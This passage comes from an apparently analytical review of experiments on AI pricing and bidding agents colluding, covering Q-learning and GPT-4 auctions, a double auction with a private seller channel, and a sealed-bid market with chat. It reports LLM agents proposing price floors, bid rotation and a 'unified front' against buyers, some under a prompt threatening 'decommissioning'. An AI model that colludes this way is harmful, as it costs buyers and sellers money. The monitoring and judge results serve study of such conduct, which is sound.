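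Two pricing experiments help separate these factors. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some of them above the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages from the firms' profits brought prices close to competitive, even with the prompt that had produced the higher prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer et al., 2026) describes a less successful attempt using a "Warden", a copy of the same small DeepSeek model that decided on fines. The average price was 1.64 with the Warden and 1.67 without it, compared with 1.47 in equilibrium. But the Warden's fines were generally only a few percent of profit, while the schedule in the two-product market started at 35%.

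Prohibitions can also work very well. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion without explaining how. Two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price without the instruction and 29% less with it, which was barely above cost. The change is large, though there were only five runs per condition. The same model did no better under the ban in the two-product market.

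After Riemer and colleagues asked a small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion, the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90. The firms' profits fell, so the model seems to have become worse at pricing rather than better at colluding. They report that similar prompts worked better on GPT-5.4. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore generalise too far when they conclude that prohibitions do not reliably bind under pressure to maximise profit. Whether a prohibition works probably depends on the model and on whether the agent can tell how to comply, which a seller in a pricing market can do by charging less.

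### Whether an agent can obey the ban

Obedience to the ban is harder to define in the two-product market. A firm that produces the competitive quantities obeys it under any sensible reading, but that firm is still partly specialised, and the ban doesn't specify how much specialisation is too much.

The same notice also instructs each agent to maximise its own firm's profit "based on market conditions". Suppose the rival makes 80 units of its cheap product and 5 of the other, as often happened in the original experiment. The firm's most profitable response is to make 57.5 units of its own cheap product and 10 of the expensive one. That puts 85% of its output into one product, enough for a severe rating. An agent that follows the profit instruction exactly could therefore appear to violate the first half of the notice.

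Specialisation is also the cheapest way to produce. Under competition, the higher-cost firm makes 26.7 units of each product at an extra $10 a unit, which wastes $533 a round across the two products. Society would be better off if each firm made only the product it makes more cheaply but still supplied the full competitive quantity. The ban also rules this out, because under it, giving up a product is an offence in itself. The harm to buyers comes from restricted output, which the notice prohibits separately. But the agents don't know the demand formula, so they can't easily work out the competitive output.

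Judging firms by their specialisation can also miss collusion. If each firm made 30 units of each product, the price would be $70, the same as under perfect division, and each would earn $1,500, more than it would by competing. Yet neither firm would be specialised and the HHI would be 0.5, so the run would be in tier 0. The monitoring program might still flag the run, since one of its signals is firms producing similar quantities for several rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. The fall from 3.10 to 1.82 is good evidence that enforcement reduced specialisation, but it doesn't establish that buyers paid less.

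### Markets with more firms

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave markets with three or more firms to future work, so the closest evidence comes from simpler games. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* includes three experiments with five GPT-4 firms. In all three, the four largest firms, which held 95% of the market, produced less than their Nash quantities, while the smallest produced more. This suggests that agents can restrict output in a larger group, but it doesn't show them dividing products.

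Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers in a pricing market, using a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and ten runs for each market size. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Market division might be easier to sustain than high prices as firms are added, provided that each firm can make one product more cheaply than any other firm can. With more firms than products, cost differences alone could not give every firm its own market, so some firms would have to share a product or leave.

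## Two bidders in a repeated first-price auction

In the two-product market, each firm could keep the product it made more cheaply. Two bidders who want the same item and value it equally cannot divide the market that way, but they can still gain at the seller's expense, either by both bidding low and leaving the winner to chance or by taking turns winning. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, by Banchio and Skrzypacz, studied how Q-learning programs bid in this situation. Fish and colleagues later put language-model agents into almost the same auction.

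### The Q-learning bidders

Each program values the item at 1 in every auction and chooses one of 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. For each possible bid b, it keeps an estimate Q(b) of the profit, now and later, that the bid will bring. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate. Now and then it experiments with a random bid, at first in 2.5% of auctions and then less and less often. After each auction it revises the estimate for the bid it has just made:

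new Q(b) = (1 − α) × old Q(b) + α × (profit + γ × highest Q)

The learning rate α, set to 0.05, controls how quickly new results replace old ones, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The estimates for the other 18 bids don't change. The program keeps no record of who won earlier auctions or what its rival bid, so it can't learn a rule such as letting its rival win if it won the last auction.

In the one-shot equilibrium, both bidders bid 0.95, the highest bid allowed. In the first-price auction, two bids of 0.90 are also an equilibrium because the steps between allowed bids are large. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. In second-price auctions, the bids and the seller's revenue both settled at 0.95. In first-price auctions, the seller received 0.24 on average, and each bidder made a profit of 0.38 per auction, compared with at most 0.05 in equilibrium.

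The first-price bids varied a lot from run to run, but within a run the two programs always settled on equal bids, so chance decided who won.

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 100 million auctions with a constant experimentation rate of 0.1% to test whether the programs got stuck at low bids because they stopped experimenting too early. First-price bids were still low most of the time, although they now moved up and down between several low levels.

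### Why first-price bids fall back together

Suppose both programs are bidding 0.20. Each wins half the time and earns 0.40 per auction on average. Eventually one of them tries 0.25, wins for certain and earns 0.75. After enough such trials, its estimate for 0.25 exceeds its estimate for 0.20, and it switches to 0.25.

The other program now loses every auction. Its estimate for 0.20 falls below its estimate for some other bid, so it starts trying alternatives. Bids below 0.25 still lose, and when it bids above 0.25 and wins, the first program starts losing and has to search too. The search stops only when both programs happen to choose the same bid.

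If both programs bid 0.25, each earns 0.375 on average, less than the 0.40 each earned when both bid 0.20. The first program hasn't bid 0.20 for a while, so its estimate for that bid still dates from when both were bidding it. Once its estimate for 0.25 falls below this old figure, the program goes back to 0.20. Banchio and Skrzypacz describe the second program as following for the same reason, or sooner if it happens to try a lower bid, after which the cycle starts again. They offer this account as an intuition drawn from their simulations and related theory, and don't claim to have proved it.

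The payment rule explains why the cycle stays at low bids in the first-price auction but not in the second-price auction. A first-price winner pays its own bid, so against a rival bidding 0.20, a bid of 0.25 earns 0.75 while a bid of 0.60 earns only 0.40. The best reply is therefore to outbid the rival by one increment, and a program that has bid too high learns to come back down to that level. A second-price winner would pay 0.20 and earn 0.80 with either bid. It gains nothing by lowering its bid, so the loser has to raise its own to match, and the next tie comes at a higher level. After enough rounds, both programs bid 0.95.

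Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against three others:

- Bidding one's value is the safe course in a second-price auction whatever the rival does, so the programs might simply find that bid more easily. But in hybrid auctions, where the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids, no bid was best against every rival, and the programs still competed fully when most of the weight was on the losing bid. Low bids became more common gradually as the weight shifted to the winner's own bid.
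- From a tie at 0.35, every higher bid raises immediate profit in a second-price auction, but in a first-price auction only those up to 0.65 do. Random experiments might therefore miss the profitable ones. Limiting experiments to the bids next to the current one removed this difference and hardly changed the results.
- Low bids might be stable in both formats but harder to reach in a second-price auction. When both formats started from a tie at 0.40, with plenty of experimentation, the second-price bids climbed back to the competitive level and the first-price bids stayed low.

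They then added an artificial pull towards lower bids, and second-price bids also tended to end below the equilibrium. This fits the one-increment explanation, but it shows only that a downward force is enough to keep bids low. It doesn't establish that outbidding by one increment supplies that force in the ordinary first-price auction. Ruling out the other explanations provides better evidence.

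The programs also fell well short of a perfect cartel, in which both would bid 0.05. This is because the rival bids more or less at random early in a run, so a bid of 0.05 wins about 5% of the time and soon gets a low estimated payoff. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added some bids of zero and below, which can never win, a bid of 0.05 beat a random rival almost 30% of the time, and the programs settled on it more often. How low the bids went therefore depended on which bids happened to do well during early exploration, rather than on a plan to maximise joint profit.

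### How robust the low bids are

First-price bids stayed low when one bidder valued the item at 1 and the other at 0.83. With three bidders, the programs reached low bids less often, but raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 restored the low bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz also added an outside bid that was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The programs then mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, whereas two perfectly colluding bidders would both bid 0.50.

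Changing the algorithm mattered much more. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids but found that they depended on the settings of the Q-learning programs. When a Q-learning program faced Exp3 or Thompson sampling, two other popular learning algorithms, the low bids disappeared. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* adds that the main bidding systems on large advertising platforms solve a different problem, which is how to spread a fixed budget over many auctions.

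The low bids also might not last forever. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion: Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall* (2024) sets out a theory of learning algorithms that covers this auction. If collusion does eventually fail here, as the subtitle suggests, it can take a very long time, since bids were still low in Banchio and Skrzypacz's run of 100 million auctions.

### Telling bidders what would have won

When Google moved its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it also began telling buyers the minimum bid that would have won. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) reports that each bidder in display advertising now receives this feedback as a single number. With only two bidders, that number is in effect the rival's bid.

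Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their programs this information and changed the learning rule to use it. After every auction, each program calculated what each of the 19 bids would have earned against the rival's actual bid and revised all 19 estimates at once. In 500 first-price runs, the bids came close to the one-shot equilibrium.

This happens because feedback replaces old estimates. Suppose the two programs move from a tie at 0.30 to a tie at 0.40. Without feedback, each would keep its old, favourable estimate for 0.30 and eventually return to that bid. With feedback, each program calculates after every auction that 0.30 would have lost and earned nothing, so its estimate for that bid falls sharply. It also calculates that 0.45 would have earned 0.55 for certain, compared with an average of 0.30 from tying at 0.40. Each program therefore moves up to 0.45, and the bids continue to rise one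 increment at a time towards the top. An occasional experiment lowers the bids, and the climb begins again.

Feedback helped here because of how the programs used it. A program that ignored it would bid as before. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the effect could reverse with more sophisticated bidders. A program that remembers the last two bids could use the same feedback to check whether its rival is following a collusive pattern such as bid rotation.

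### Language-model agents in the same auction

A language-model agent is a bidder of that more sophisticated kind, because it reads a history of earlier rounds and keeps notes. Fish and colleagues ran the first-price auction in March 2024 with two agents using GPT-4-0613, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In each run, both agents had the same fixed valuation v of $1, $3.20 or $10. The agents ran in the same loop as in the pricing market and could not message each other.

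After every round, the losing agent learned the winning bid and the winning agent learned what bid would have been enough, so each knew roughly what its rival had bid. In the one-shot equilibrium, both bid v and earn nothing. Because the results were rounded to the cent, there are also equilibria with bids one cent lower, but these earn each bidder at most half a cent per round.

Fish and colleagues used two prompts that both gave long-run profit as the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore. The prompts differed only in one reminder, which was that "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits (when you win)" in the first and that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction" in the second. The researchers ran four 300-round simulations for each combination of prompt and valuation, 24 in all.

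Agents with the lower-payments reminder often bid well below their valuation, and their average profit was 0.115v per round. Agents with the winning reminder bid approximately their full valuation and earned 0.006v. The two bidders and the seller share the item's value, so the seller received about 77% of it with the lower-payments reminder and 99% with the winning reminder.

| | Q-learning, no feedback | Q-learning, feedback | GPT-4, lower-payments reminder | GPT-4, winning reminder |
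|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 500 | 12 | 12 |
| Auctions per run | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Average price as share of value | 24% | about 90% | 77% | 99% |
| Average profit per bidder as share of value | 38% | about 5% | 11.5% | 0.6% |

The difference in profit between the two prompts is statistically significant (p < 0.01, Welch's t-test). The test correctly uses only one bidder from each run, because two bidders in the same auction don't provide independent evidence. Fish and colleagues also found that bids under the first prompt were below v on average (p < 0.01). That result is easier to get than it sounds, because a sensible bidder never bids above its valuation, so any experimenting brings the average below v.

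They describe the auction results as similar to those from their pricing market, but this is true only of the first prompt. In the pricing market, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, though by different amounts. In the auction, one sentence about winning removed almost all of the bidders' profit.

The first prompt nudges the agent towards low bids and the second towards high ones. An advertiser might reasonably write either sentence, so it is hard to say which prompt better represents ordinary use. The experiment shows that harmless-looking wording can cost a seller nearly a quarter of the item's value. Fish and colleagues report no auction runs with neither reminder, so their results don't show how GPT-4 would bid without one.

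### What the feedback does and doesn't explain

The GPT-4 agents had the feedback that made the Q-learning programs compete, but they still bid low under the first prompt. Without that feedback, the Q-learning programs returned to low bids because they couldn't tell that a low bid would now lose. That explanation doesn't carry over unchanged to the GPT-4 agents, whose histories showed when they had lost and what bid had beaten them.

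A seller can't count on minimum-bid-to-win feedback to keep language-model bidders competitive. The Q-learning bidders had a rule that used the feedback to recalculate the value of every bid, whereas a language model receives it as text in the prompt and may or may not do the calculation. Fish and colleagues didn't run the auction without feedback, so we can't tell from their data whether it raised the agents' bids, lowered them or made no difference.

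One published example, from a run with the first prompt and a $1 item, suggests how feedback can move bids in both directions. The agent won the first round with a bid of $0.90, then learned that $0.30 would have been enough. It wrote in its notes that the competition was low and planned a much lower bid. In the second round it bid $0.40 and lost to a bid of $0.50. The feedback had led the agent to cut its bid by more than half, while its rival had raised its own. The agent's cut resembles the downward half of the one-increment mechanism, where a winner that has overpaid lowers its bid towards its rival's, but two rounds are too few to show where the bids ended up.

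An agent also loses almost nothing by experimenting with low bids in this auction. If the rival bids its full valuation, the agent earns nothing whether it matches that bid or bids half as much. Banchio and Skrzypacz noticed this problem in their own design and capped bids at 0.95 so that competing always earned a small profit. In the auction of Fish and colleagues, a bidder earns only a fraction of a cent more by staying at the competitive level than by bidding lower, so an agent told to explore and reminded that low bids save money has almost no reason to stay there.

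The agents may also have been poor competitors. If two bidders each independently picked a random bid between 31% and 100% of the item's value, the winner would also pay 77% of the value on average, and each bidder would earn an average of 0.115v. Average profit therefore doesn't show whether the agents bid this haphazardly or held their bids down because each expected the other to do the same.

Another possible explanation is that 300 rounds were too few. The Q-learning programs with feedback outbid the rival's last bid by one cent in every round, which eventually leads to full competition. But if two agents did this starting at $5 for a $10 item, the bids would have reached only $8 after 300 rounds. If slow climbing were the main cause, the runs with a $1 item should have ended closer to full value than those with a $10 item. The average profits that Fish and colleagues report pool all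 three valuations, so they can't be used to test this. GPT-4 agents also tend to change their bids by more than a cent at a time, as the example shows, which makes this explanation less likely than random scatter.

Evidence of punishment would help distinguish these possibilities. Fish and colleagues looked for it in their pricing market but report no such analysis for the auction.

### Depressed bidding or bid rotation

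The Q-learning programs settled on equal bids and had no memory, which they would have needed to take turns, so both were clearly bidding low.

The GPT-4 agents had the means to take turns winning, since they could see who had won each round and record whose turn it was. They wouldn't have needed a message to get started. Banchio and Skrzypacz suggest that two bidders could bid equally in the first auction, after which each winner lets the other win the next one.

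However, rotation requires more patience than bidding low together. With prices close to zero, a bidder that waits for its turn can expect v × δ/(1 − δ²), which exceeds the v it could get by cheating immediately only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.62. When both bid low and split the wins by chance, a discount factor of about 0.5 is enough.

Fish and colleagues report average bids and profits but not the order of wins. Low average bids fit either pattern, since a bidder in a rotation also bids low when it is meant to lose. Profits are more informative, because in a working rotation the loser bids low and the winner can pay very little. The winner here would even have learned how much it had overpaid. The average price was 77% of the value, which is far too high for two agents that were reliably taking turns.

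The result is therefore best described as depressed bidding, with no evidence of rotation. Rotation in one or two of the 12 runs could still go unnoticed in the average. It would be easy to see in the order of wins, because the winner would change after every round instead of about half the time, as expected by chance.

### How far the result reaches

Real bidders rarely have equal, fixed values. This simplification makes the low bids easy to recognise, because any bid far below v is uncompetitive. When values differ and bidders know only their own, bidding below one's value is normal. For example, if each of two bidders has a value that is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, the competitive first-price bid is half of one's value. Bichler and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell from real auction data whether bids are competitive, since they don't know the bidders'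 values. In their simulations with varying values, the learning algorithms showed no systematic departure from equilibrium. None of these experiments tested language models with varying values.

Each agent also faced only one rival, which ran on the same model with the same prompt. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing market, language-model agents failed to sustain high prices against Q-learning programs because the programs couldn't interpret the agents' attempts to signal cooperation through pricing patterns. Many advertising auctions have more than two bidders, and those bidders use different software, so agents would probably find it harder to keep bids low there.

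GPT-4-0613 is a very old model, and the 2026 rerun by Fish and colleagues on GPT-5.2 left out the auction. The other recent evidence is indirect because it concerns sellers setting prices. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tried the same pricing prompts on GPT-6-Luna in a small pilot and had to abandon the test because fresh agents did not price competitively by default. That suggests the tendency to price high hasn't gone away.

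*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* involves repeated bidding. Its agents cut their bids sharply within a few rounds, in one case from 2 to 0.1, and kept them low. But their prompt set "a low-bid cooperation state" as the goal and included instructions to match a rival's low bids and punish exploitation with high ones. The result shows that the agents can carry out this strategy when instructed to. These studies do not test whether a current model would arrive at it in a first-price auction with only a profit goal.

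## Sellers who can message each other in a double auction

The GPT-4 bidders in the first-price auction could influence each other only through their bids. In July 2025, Agrawal and colleagues published an experiment in which competing sellers also had a private message channel. With the channel, the average trade price was $2.81 higher, but the sellers made less profit. It is hard to say how much of the price increase was due to collusion, because the market has no single competitive price to compare the results with.

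### The market

Five buyers and five sellers trade a heavy metal in lots. The prompts don't name the metal, so that the models can't rely on real prices they may know. Each lot costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer, so every trade creates $20 for the two sides to share. Each agent's prompt gives only that agent's own cost or value.

In a continuous double auction, traders can post offers at any time. The simulation approximates this with 30 rounds, labeled "hours" in the prompts. Each agent can post one offer per hour, and all offers go into public queues. At the end of the hour, the program pairs the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair trades at the price halfway between the bid and the ask. No agent can trade more than one lot per hour.

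The first offers strongly influenced the rest of a session, so the researchers drew them at random, with bids between $80 and $85 and asks between $95 and $100. Buyers and sellers therefore started at least $10 apart.

The prompt tells sellers to maximize their profit by the last hour and to balance high margins against making sales. In the basic version, sellers read each other's hourly messages before choosing their next ask. Buyers cannot message each other. Most agents ran on GPT-4.1, and some comparisons also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from the first half of 2025.

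Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But with five sellers willing to accept anything above $80 and five buyers willing to pay anything below $100, supply equals demand at every price in between. Suppose all ten agents offer $96. Every seller sells one lot and earns $16. A seller that asks $95 instead still sells one lot, but at $95.50, so it earns 50 cents less. A seller that asks more than $96 sells nothing, and a buyer that bids less than $96 buys nothing. It is therefore a one-shot Nash equilibrium for everyone to offer $96, and the same is true of $84 and $90.

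Once the sellers have settled on a high price, none of them gains by undercutting the others, even if it ignores future profits. With a sixth seller, one would be left without a buyer each hour, so the sellers would have a reason to undercut each other until the price was close to $80.

The random opening offers average $82.50 for bids and $97.50 for asks, so buyers and sellers who concede at the same speed will also meet at $90. The average trade price mainly shows which side conceded more.

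### How the experiment measures collusion

Agrawal and colleagues look for coordination among the sellers and for prices above $90. They track the sellers' average ask, how far apart the asks are, the average trade price and the sellers' total profit. To measure coordination, they have another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's private reflections, plans and notes for the hour and give a score from 1 to 4. They withhold the messages from this model to see how much collusive intent is visible in the reasoning alone.

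High asks show the price sellers want, but a seller can ask $99 all session without selling anything. Trade prices leave out unsold lots. Similar asks may be a sign of coordination, but sellers can also arrive at them by copying each other, since the queue is public.

The judge's instructions cover strategies that a seller only "considered", so a seller that thinks about holding prices with its rivals and then undercuts them could still score highly. The judge doesn't see the messages, so it could also miss an agreement that appears only there. The messages can still influence the score through what sellers write elsewhere. In one published example, a seller wrote in its private notes that the messages confirm a unified front among sellers. A messaging channel may therefore raise the score by giving sellers more to write about, even if it doesn't change their prices.

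To test the judge's reliability, the researchers had it score 500 rounds ten times each. Its scores were very consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.948 (1 is perfect agreement), but without human ratings for comparison we don't know how accurate they are.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) uses a stricter rule for messages between simulated retailers. A message counts as explicit collusion only if it concerns what the agents sell to customers and would harm outsiders, such as those customers. One seller's message in the double auction, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now", would probably qualify, but a private note that rivals are asking high prices would not.

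### What the channel changed

The table gives the average results for each condition, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the sellers' total profit by the average profit per lot. At most 150 lots could be sold in a session.

| | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no channel | $87.71 [86.18, 89.69] | $613 [385, 919] | 79 |
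| GPT-4.1, channel | $90.52 [88.06, 92.87] | $451 [381, 521] | 43 |
| Channel and pressure | $96.26 [95.84, 96.60] | $378 [200, 593] | 23 |
| Channel and monitoring | $86.24 [85.15, 87.30] | $365 [258, 481] | 58 |
| Channel, pressure and monitoring | $96.16 [95.65, 96.55] | $450 [326, 579] | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 sellers, buyers of both models | $91.44 [89.57, 93.22] | $603 [474, 746] | 53 |
| Mixed sellers, buyers of both models | $89.37 [87.82, 90.97] | $638 [452, 812] | 68 |
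| Claude sellers, buyers of both models | $88.63 [86.33, 90.97] | $536 [463, 613] | 62 |

Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions with the channel and ten without. The published intervals imply a 95% interval of roughly −$0.2 to $5.8 for the $2.81 difference in price, so the channel probably raised prices, but chance could also explain the result. The asks differed more clearly, staying above $90 on average and moving closer together over time with the channel, whereas they were no longer above $90 after the first ten hours without it. The judge also gave higher coordination scores when sellers could message each other.

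The sellers' profit was 26% lower when they could message each other, although the two intervals overlap. The sellers seem to have earned more per lot but sold only about half as many. By the same rough arithmetic, the buyers' total gain fell from about $980 to $410, and more of that loss came from missed trades than from higher prices.

The sellers were not an effective cartel. If they had sold every lot at $85 from the first hour, they would have earned $750, more than the average in any condition. All five could sell in the same hour, so they also had no need to take turns, which agents had proposed in a sealed-bid market with chat.

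### Mixed groups and Claude's concessions

Agrawal and colleagues compared groups of five GPT-4.1 sellers, five Claude sellers, and three GPT-4.1 sellers with two Claude sellers. The buyers included both models. The mixed group's average price was $2.07 lower than the GPT-4.1 group's (interval about −$4.5 to $0.3) and $0.74 higher than the Claude group's.

The researchers had thought that sellers running on the same model might favour each other in a mixed group, but the prices show no sign of this. If each seller in the mixed group had behaved as it did in a group running only its own model, the average price would have been about $90.30, close to the actual $89.37. The mixed group had the highest average profit, though its interval overlaps with those of the other two groups, so there is no evidence that mixing models keeps sellers from doing well. Cahyono notes a similar result from the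 pricing market of Keppo and colleagues, where collusion persisted between models of different sizes.

Claude sellers charged $2.81 less than GPT-4.1 sellers on average, with an interval for the difference of about −$5.8 to $0.1. Agrawal and colleagues report that Claude sellers coordinated less and were more willing to lower their asks to secure a trade, but they don't test why. The prompt told sellers to balance margins against sales, and Claude may simply have given more weight to sales. Claude sellers sold an estimated 62 lots and GPT-4.1 sellers 53, which fits this explanation. The extra sales didn't make up for the lower prices, and Claude sellers earned $66 less in total.

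Such a difference can arise without collusion. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, ran a double auction with no message channel and a competitive price of $2.00. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted offers when bid and ask were still about $0.50 apart, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap was almost zero. Claude's concessions to buyers could also be a bargaining habit, unrelated to its willingness to cooperate with rivals. Running the Claude sellers without the message channel would help separate the effects of bargaining habits and willingness to cooperate.

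Claude buyers may also have been accommodating. GPT-4.1 sellers earned $603 when some buyers ran on Claude, compared with $451 in the basic market, although these intervals also overlap.

### Pressure to earn more, and monitoring

In the pressure condition, each seller's prompt included a message from its company's chief executive. The message said that management was tracking the average price of the seller's closed trades, and that a seller that failed to keep healthy margins would be "decommissioned". The pressure raised the average trade price by $5.74 (interval about $3.3 to $8.2), the largest increase in the experiment. But the sellers sold only about 23 lots per session, and their average profit was $73 lower than without the pressure.

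The message rewards high prices more than profit, because a seller can keep its average price up by refusing low-priced trades. The sellers seem to have acted on this incentive. Their opening asks averaged $97.50 and the average trade price was $96.26, so they hardly lowered their asks, and the buyers raised their bids to meet them. One seller kept its ask at $96.77 in the tenth hour, when nobody had sold anything, and praised the sellers' "coalition discipline".

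That phrase is evidence of an attempt to coordinate, but all five sellers had received the same instruction and could have held out without any agreement, a possibility Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. They report no pressure sessions without the channel, so we can't tell how much the messages contributed to the higher prices.

Monitoring the sellers' messages lowered the average price by $4.28 (interval about $1.6 to $6.9) when the sellers were under no pressure. This brought it to $86.24, slightly below the price without a messaging channel. When the sellers were under pressure, monitoring changed the average price by only ten cents.

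### The pilot with GPT-6-Luna

In October 2026, Cahyono reran this market with GPT-6-Luna to find out whether collusion between agents continues after its original cause is gone. The test needed fresh agents to compete by default, so that if agents with a history of collusion kept prices high, that history would explain why.

Five sessions ran for 20 hours with the message channel and pressure from the chief executive. Cahyono then ran four ten-hour continuations of each session. One kept the pressure, one removed it silently, one removed it with an announcement, and one removed it and wiped the sellers' memories and messages.

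When the sessions split, one was trading at $97.13 and the other four at between $86.68 and $90.50. Under each of the four changes, every session stayed at its last price for all ten hours, even when the sellers' memories had been wiped. Those sellers could still read the public record of trades, and they matched the price there.

Cahyono therefore couldn't distinguish persistent collusion from inertia and set the market aside. Cahyono's explanation is that no seller gains by undercutting when each buyer and seller trades one lot per hour, so nothing pulls the price back to $90. In the session at $97.13, the wiped sellers kept the price high with no pressure and no memory of any agreement, so a stable high price in this market doesn't prove that an agreement is continuing.

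The pilot also shows that similar asks are weak evidence of collusion. All five sellers asked the same price in every hour of every session, including the sessions where they sold for less than $90.

Pressure strongly affected GPT-4.1, but its effect on the newer GPT-6-Luna was less clear, since four of the five sessions were near or below $90 after 20 hours of pressure. Five sessions are too few to tell whether GPT-6-Luna responds less.

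### How much of the original result is collusion

The lack of a competitive default most affects the claim that the sellers charged more than competition would allow. Averages of $90.52 and $96.26 are above the midpoint, but competing agents have no particular reason to end up there.

Language models may miss the competitive price even when a market has one. Struski and colleagues gave 11 buyers and 11 sellers different private values, so that supply and demand crossed at $2.00, and ran the market ten times per model. In the fifth and last round, the average price was $2.24 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $2.13 with GPT-5.4 mini and $1.82 with GPT-5.4. Human traders in the 1962 experiment that this one copied reached $2.03. Because two of the three models ended above the competitive price without being able to send messages, Struski and colleagues warn against treating high prices as proof of collusion.

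They raise the same doubt about the one-cent cuts that Agrawal and colleagues interpret as possible signals of cooperation. In their own market, the vast majority of improved offers changed the price by one cent. A seller that makes such a cut gives up almost nothing and gets ahead of its rivals, so the cut has an ordinary competitive purpose. This is also true in the market where sellers can message each other, because the lowest asks are matched with buyers first.

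These objections are less serious for the comparison between sellers with and without the channel. Both groups ran on the same model in the same market, so a general tendency to misprice can't explain a difference between them. In some messages, sellers also plainly proposed keeping prices up at the buyers' expense. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4.1 sellers will attempt explicit collusion when they have a private channel, but weaker evidence that their attempts raise trade prices.

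It is much weaker evidence about whether such sellers would keep a deal that was worth breaking. Once buyers accept a high price, a seller loses nothing by staying at it. Before then, while buyers are still holding out, a seller is somewhat tempted to lower its price and make a sale at once, which would also show the other buyers that waiting works. Human sellers who are allowed to talk face more temptation in ordinary double auctions, where a seller who breaks the deal can take rivals' customers.

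*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) sets out a test in which sellers can make non-binding announcements to each other, both in a market with enough demand for all of them and in one where demand is scarce. In theory, announcements could support collusion only when demand is scarce, because the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma only in that market, where each gains by breaking a deal that benefits them all. Adding a sixth seller to the double auction would have a similar effect to scarce demand, because the sellers would then have to resist undercutting each other to keep the price well above $80.

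## Turn-taking agreements in a sealed-bid market with chat

The five sellers in the double auction had no need to take turns. In 2025 Lech Mazur, who publishes tests of language models on GitHub, ran a market with only three sellers, whose costs could differ, and several of his agents explicitly proposed bid rotation. His post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* is probably the clearest record of such proposals, but it provides much less evidence about whether the sellers then took turns.

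### The market and the prompt

Six language-model agents, three buyers and three sellers, trade for eight rounds. In each round, every agent submits a sealed bid or ask. Mazur adapted the market from an earlier benchmark without chat, described in *BAZAAR*. In that benchmark, the program matches and prices trades as in the double auction, and all quotes and trades become public after the round. The version with chat keeps the midpoint price and lets agents see past trades. The agents' private values and costs cluster around a common point, which limits the number of profitable trades.

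The prompt gives the agent one goal, to maximise cumulative profit over the whole session. It describes the market as a new exchange for "highly illiquid or unique assets" and adds realistic details, such as a 20-millisecond data delay. It compares the message channel to WhatsApp. An agent can write privately to any buyer or seller that accepts messages, or stay silent by sending an empty message.

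The prompt also describes the agent as "solely" an execution algorithm, and assigns broader strategy, capital allocation and risk checks to a separate system. An agent could take this to mean that staying within the law is somebody else's job, although the prompt doesn't mention the law. Mazur reports no runs without this passage, so we don't know how much it affected the agents' behavior. He suggests testing an explicit order to comply with antitrust law in future work.

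### What the illegality scores measure

OpenAI's o3 read the game logs and gave an "illegality score" out of 10 for evidence of anti-competitive conduct. The table shows how often each model's games scored 7 or more. The last column is the model's rating in the earlier benchmark without chat, which depends on how its profits compared with those of other agents.

| Model | Games scoring 7 or more | Trading rating without chat |
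|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% | 6.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% | 6.55 |
| o4-mini | 62% | 6.77 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 57% | 6.52 |
| o3 | 51% | 7.37 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 47% | 4.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 7.20 |
| Claude Opus 4 (no reasoning) | 36% | 6.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (no reasoning) | 32% | 7.09 |
| Grok 3 Mini (high reasoning) | 30% | not rated |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26% | 5.22 |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 5.89 |
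| Grok 3 (no reasoning) | 19% | not rated |

Better traders were not much more likely to collude, with a rank correlation of about 0.3 across the 11 models that have both figures. Reasoning seems to matter more. The six models that reason at length before answering average 55%, compared with 31% for the six that don't. These averages exclude Qwen 3, which can do either. But the groups also differ in age and developer, so reasoning may not be the cause.

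An agent can get a high score for trying to form a cartel, even if the attempt fails. One DeepSeek R1 agent received 10 out of 10 because it "explicitly solicited" minimum prices from the other sellers. High-scoring agents usually don't propose rotation. Of the 26 examples Mazur publishes from the main version of the market, two for each model, o3 describes only five as rotation or turn-taking. Most of the others are attempts to set a price floor.

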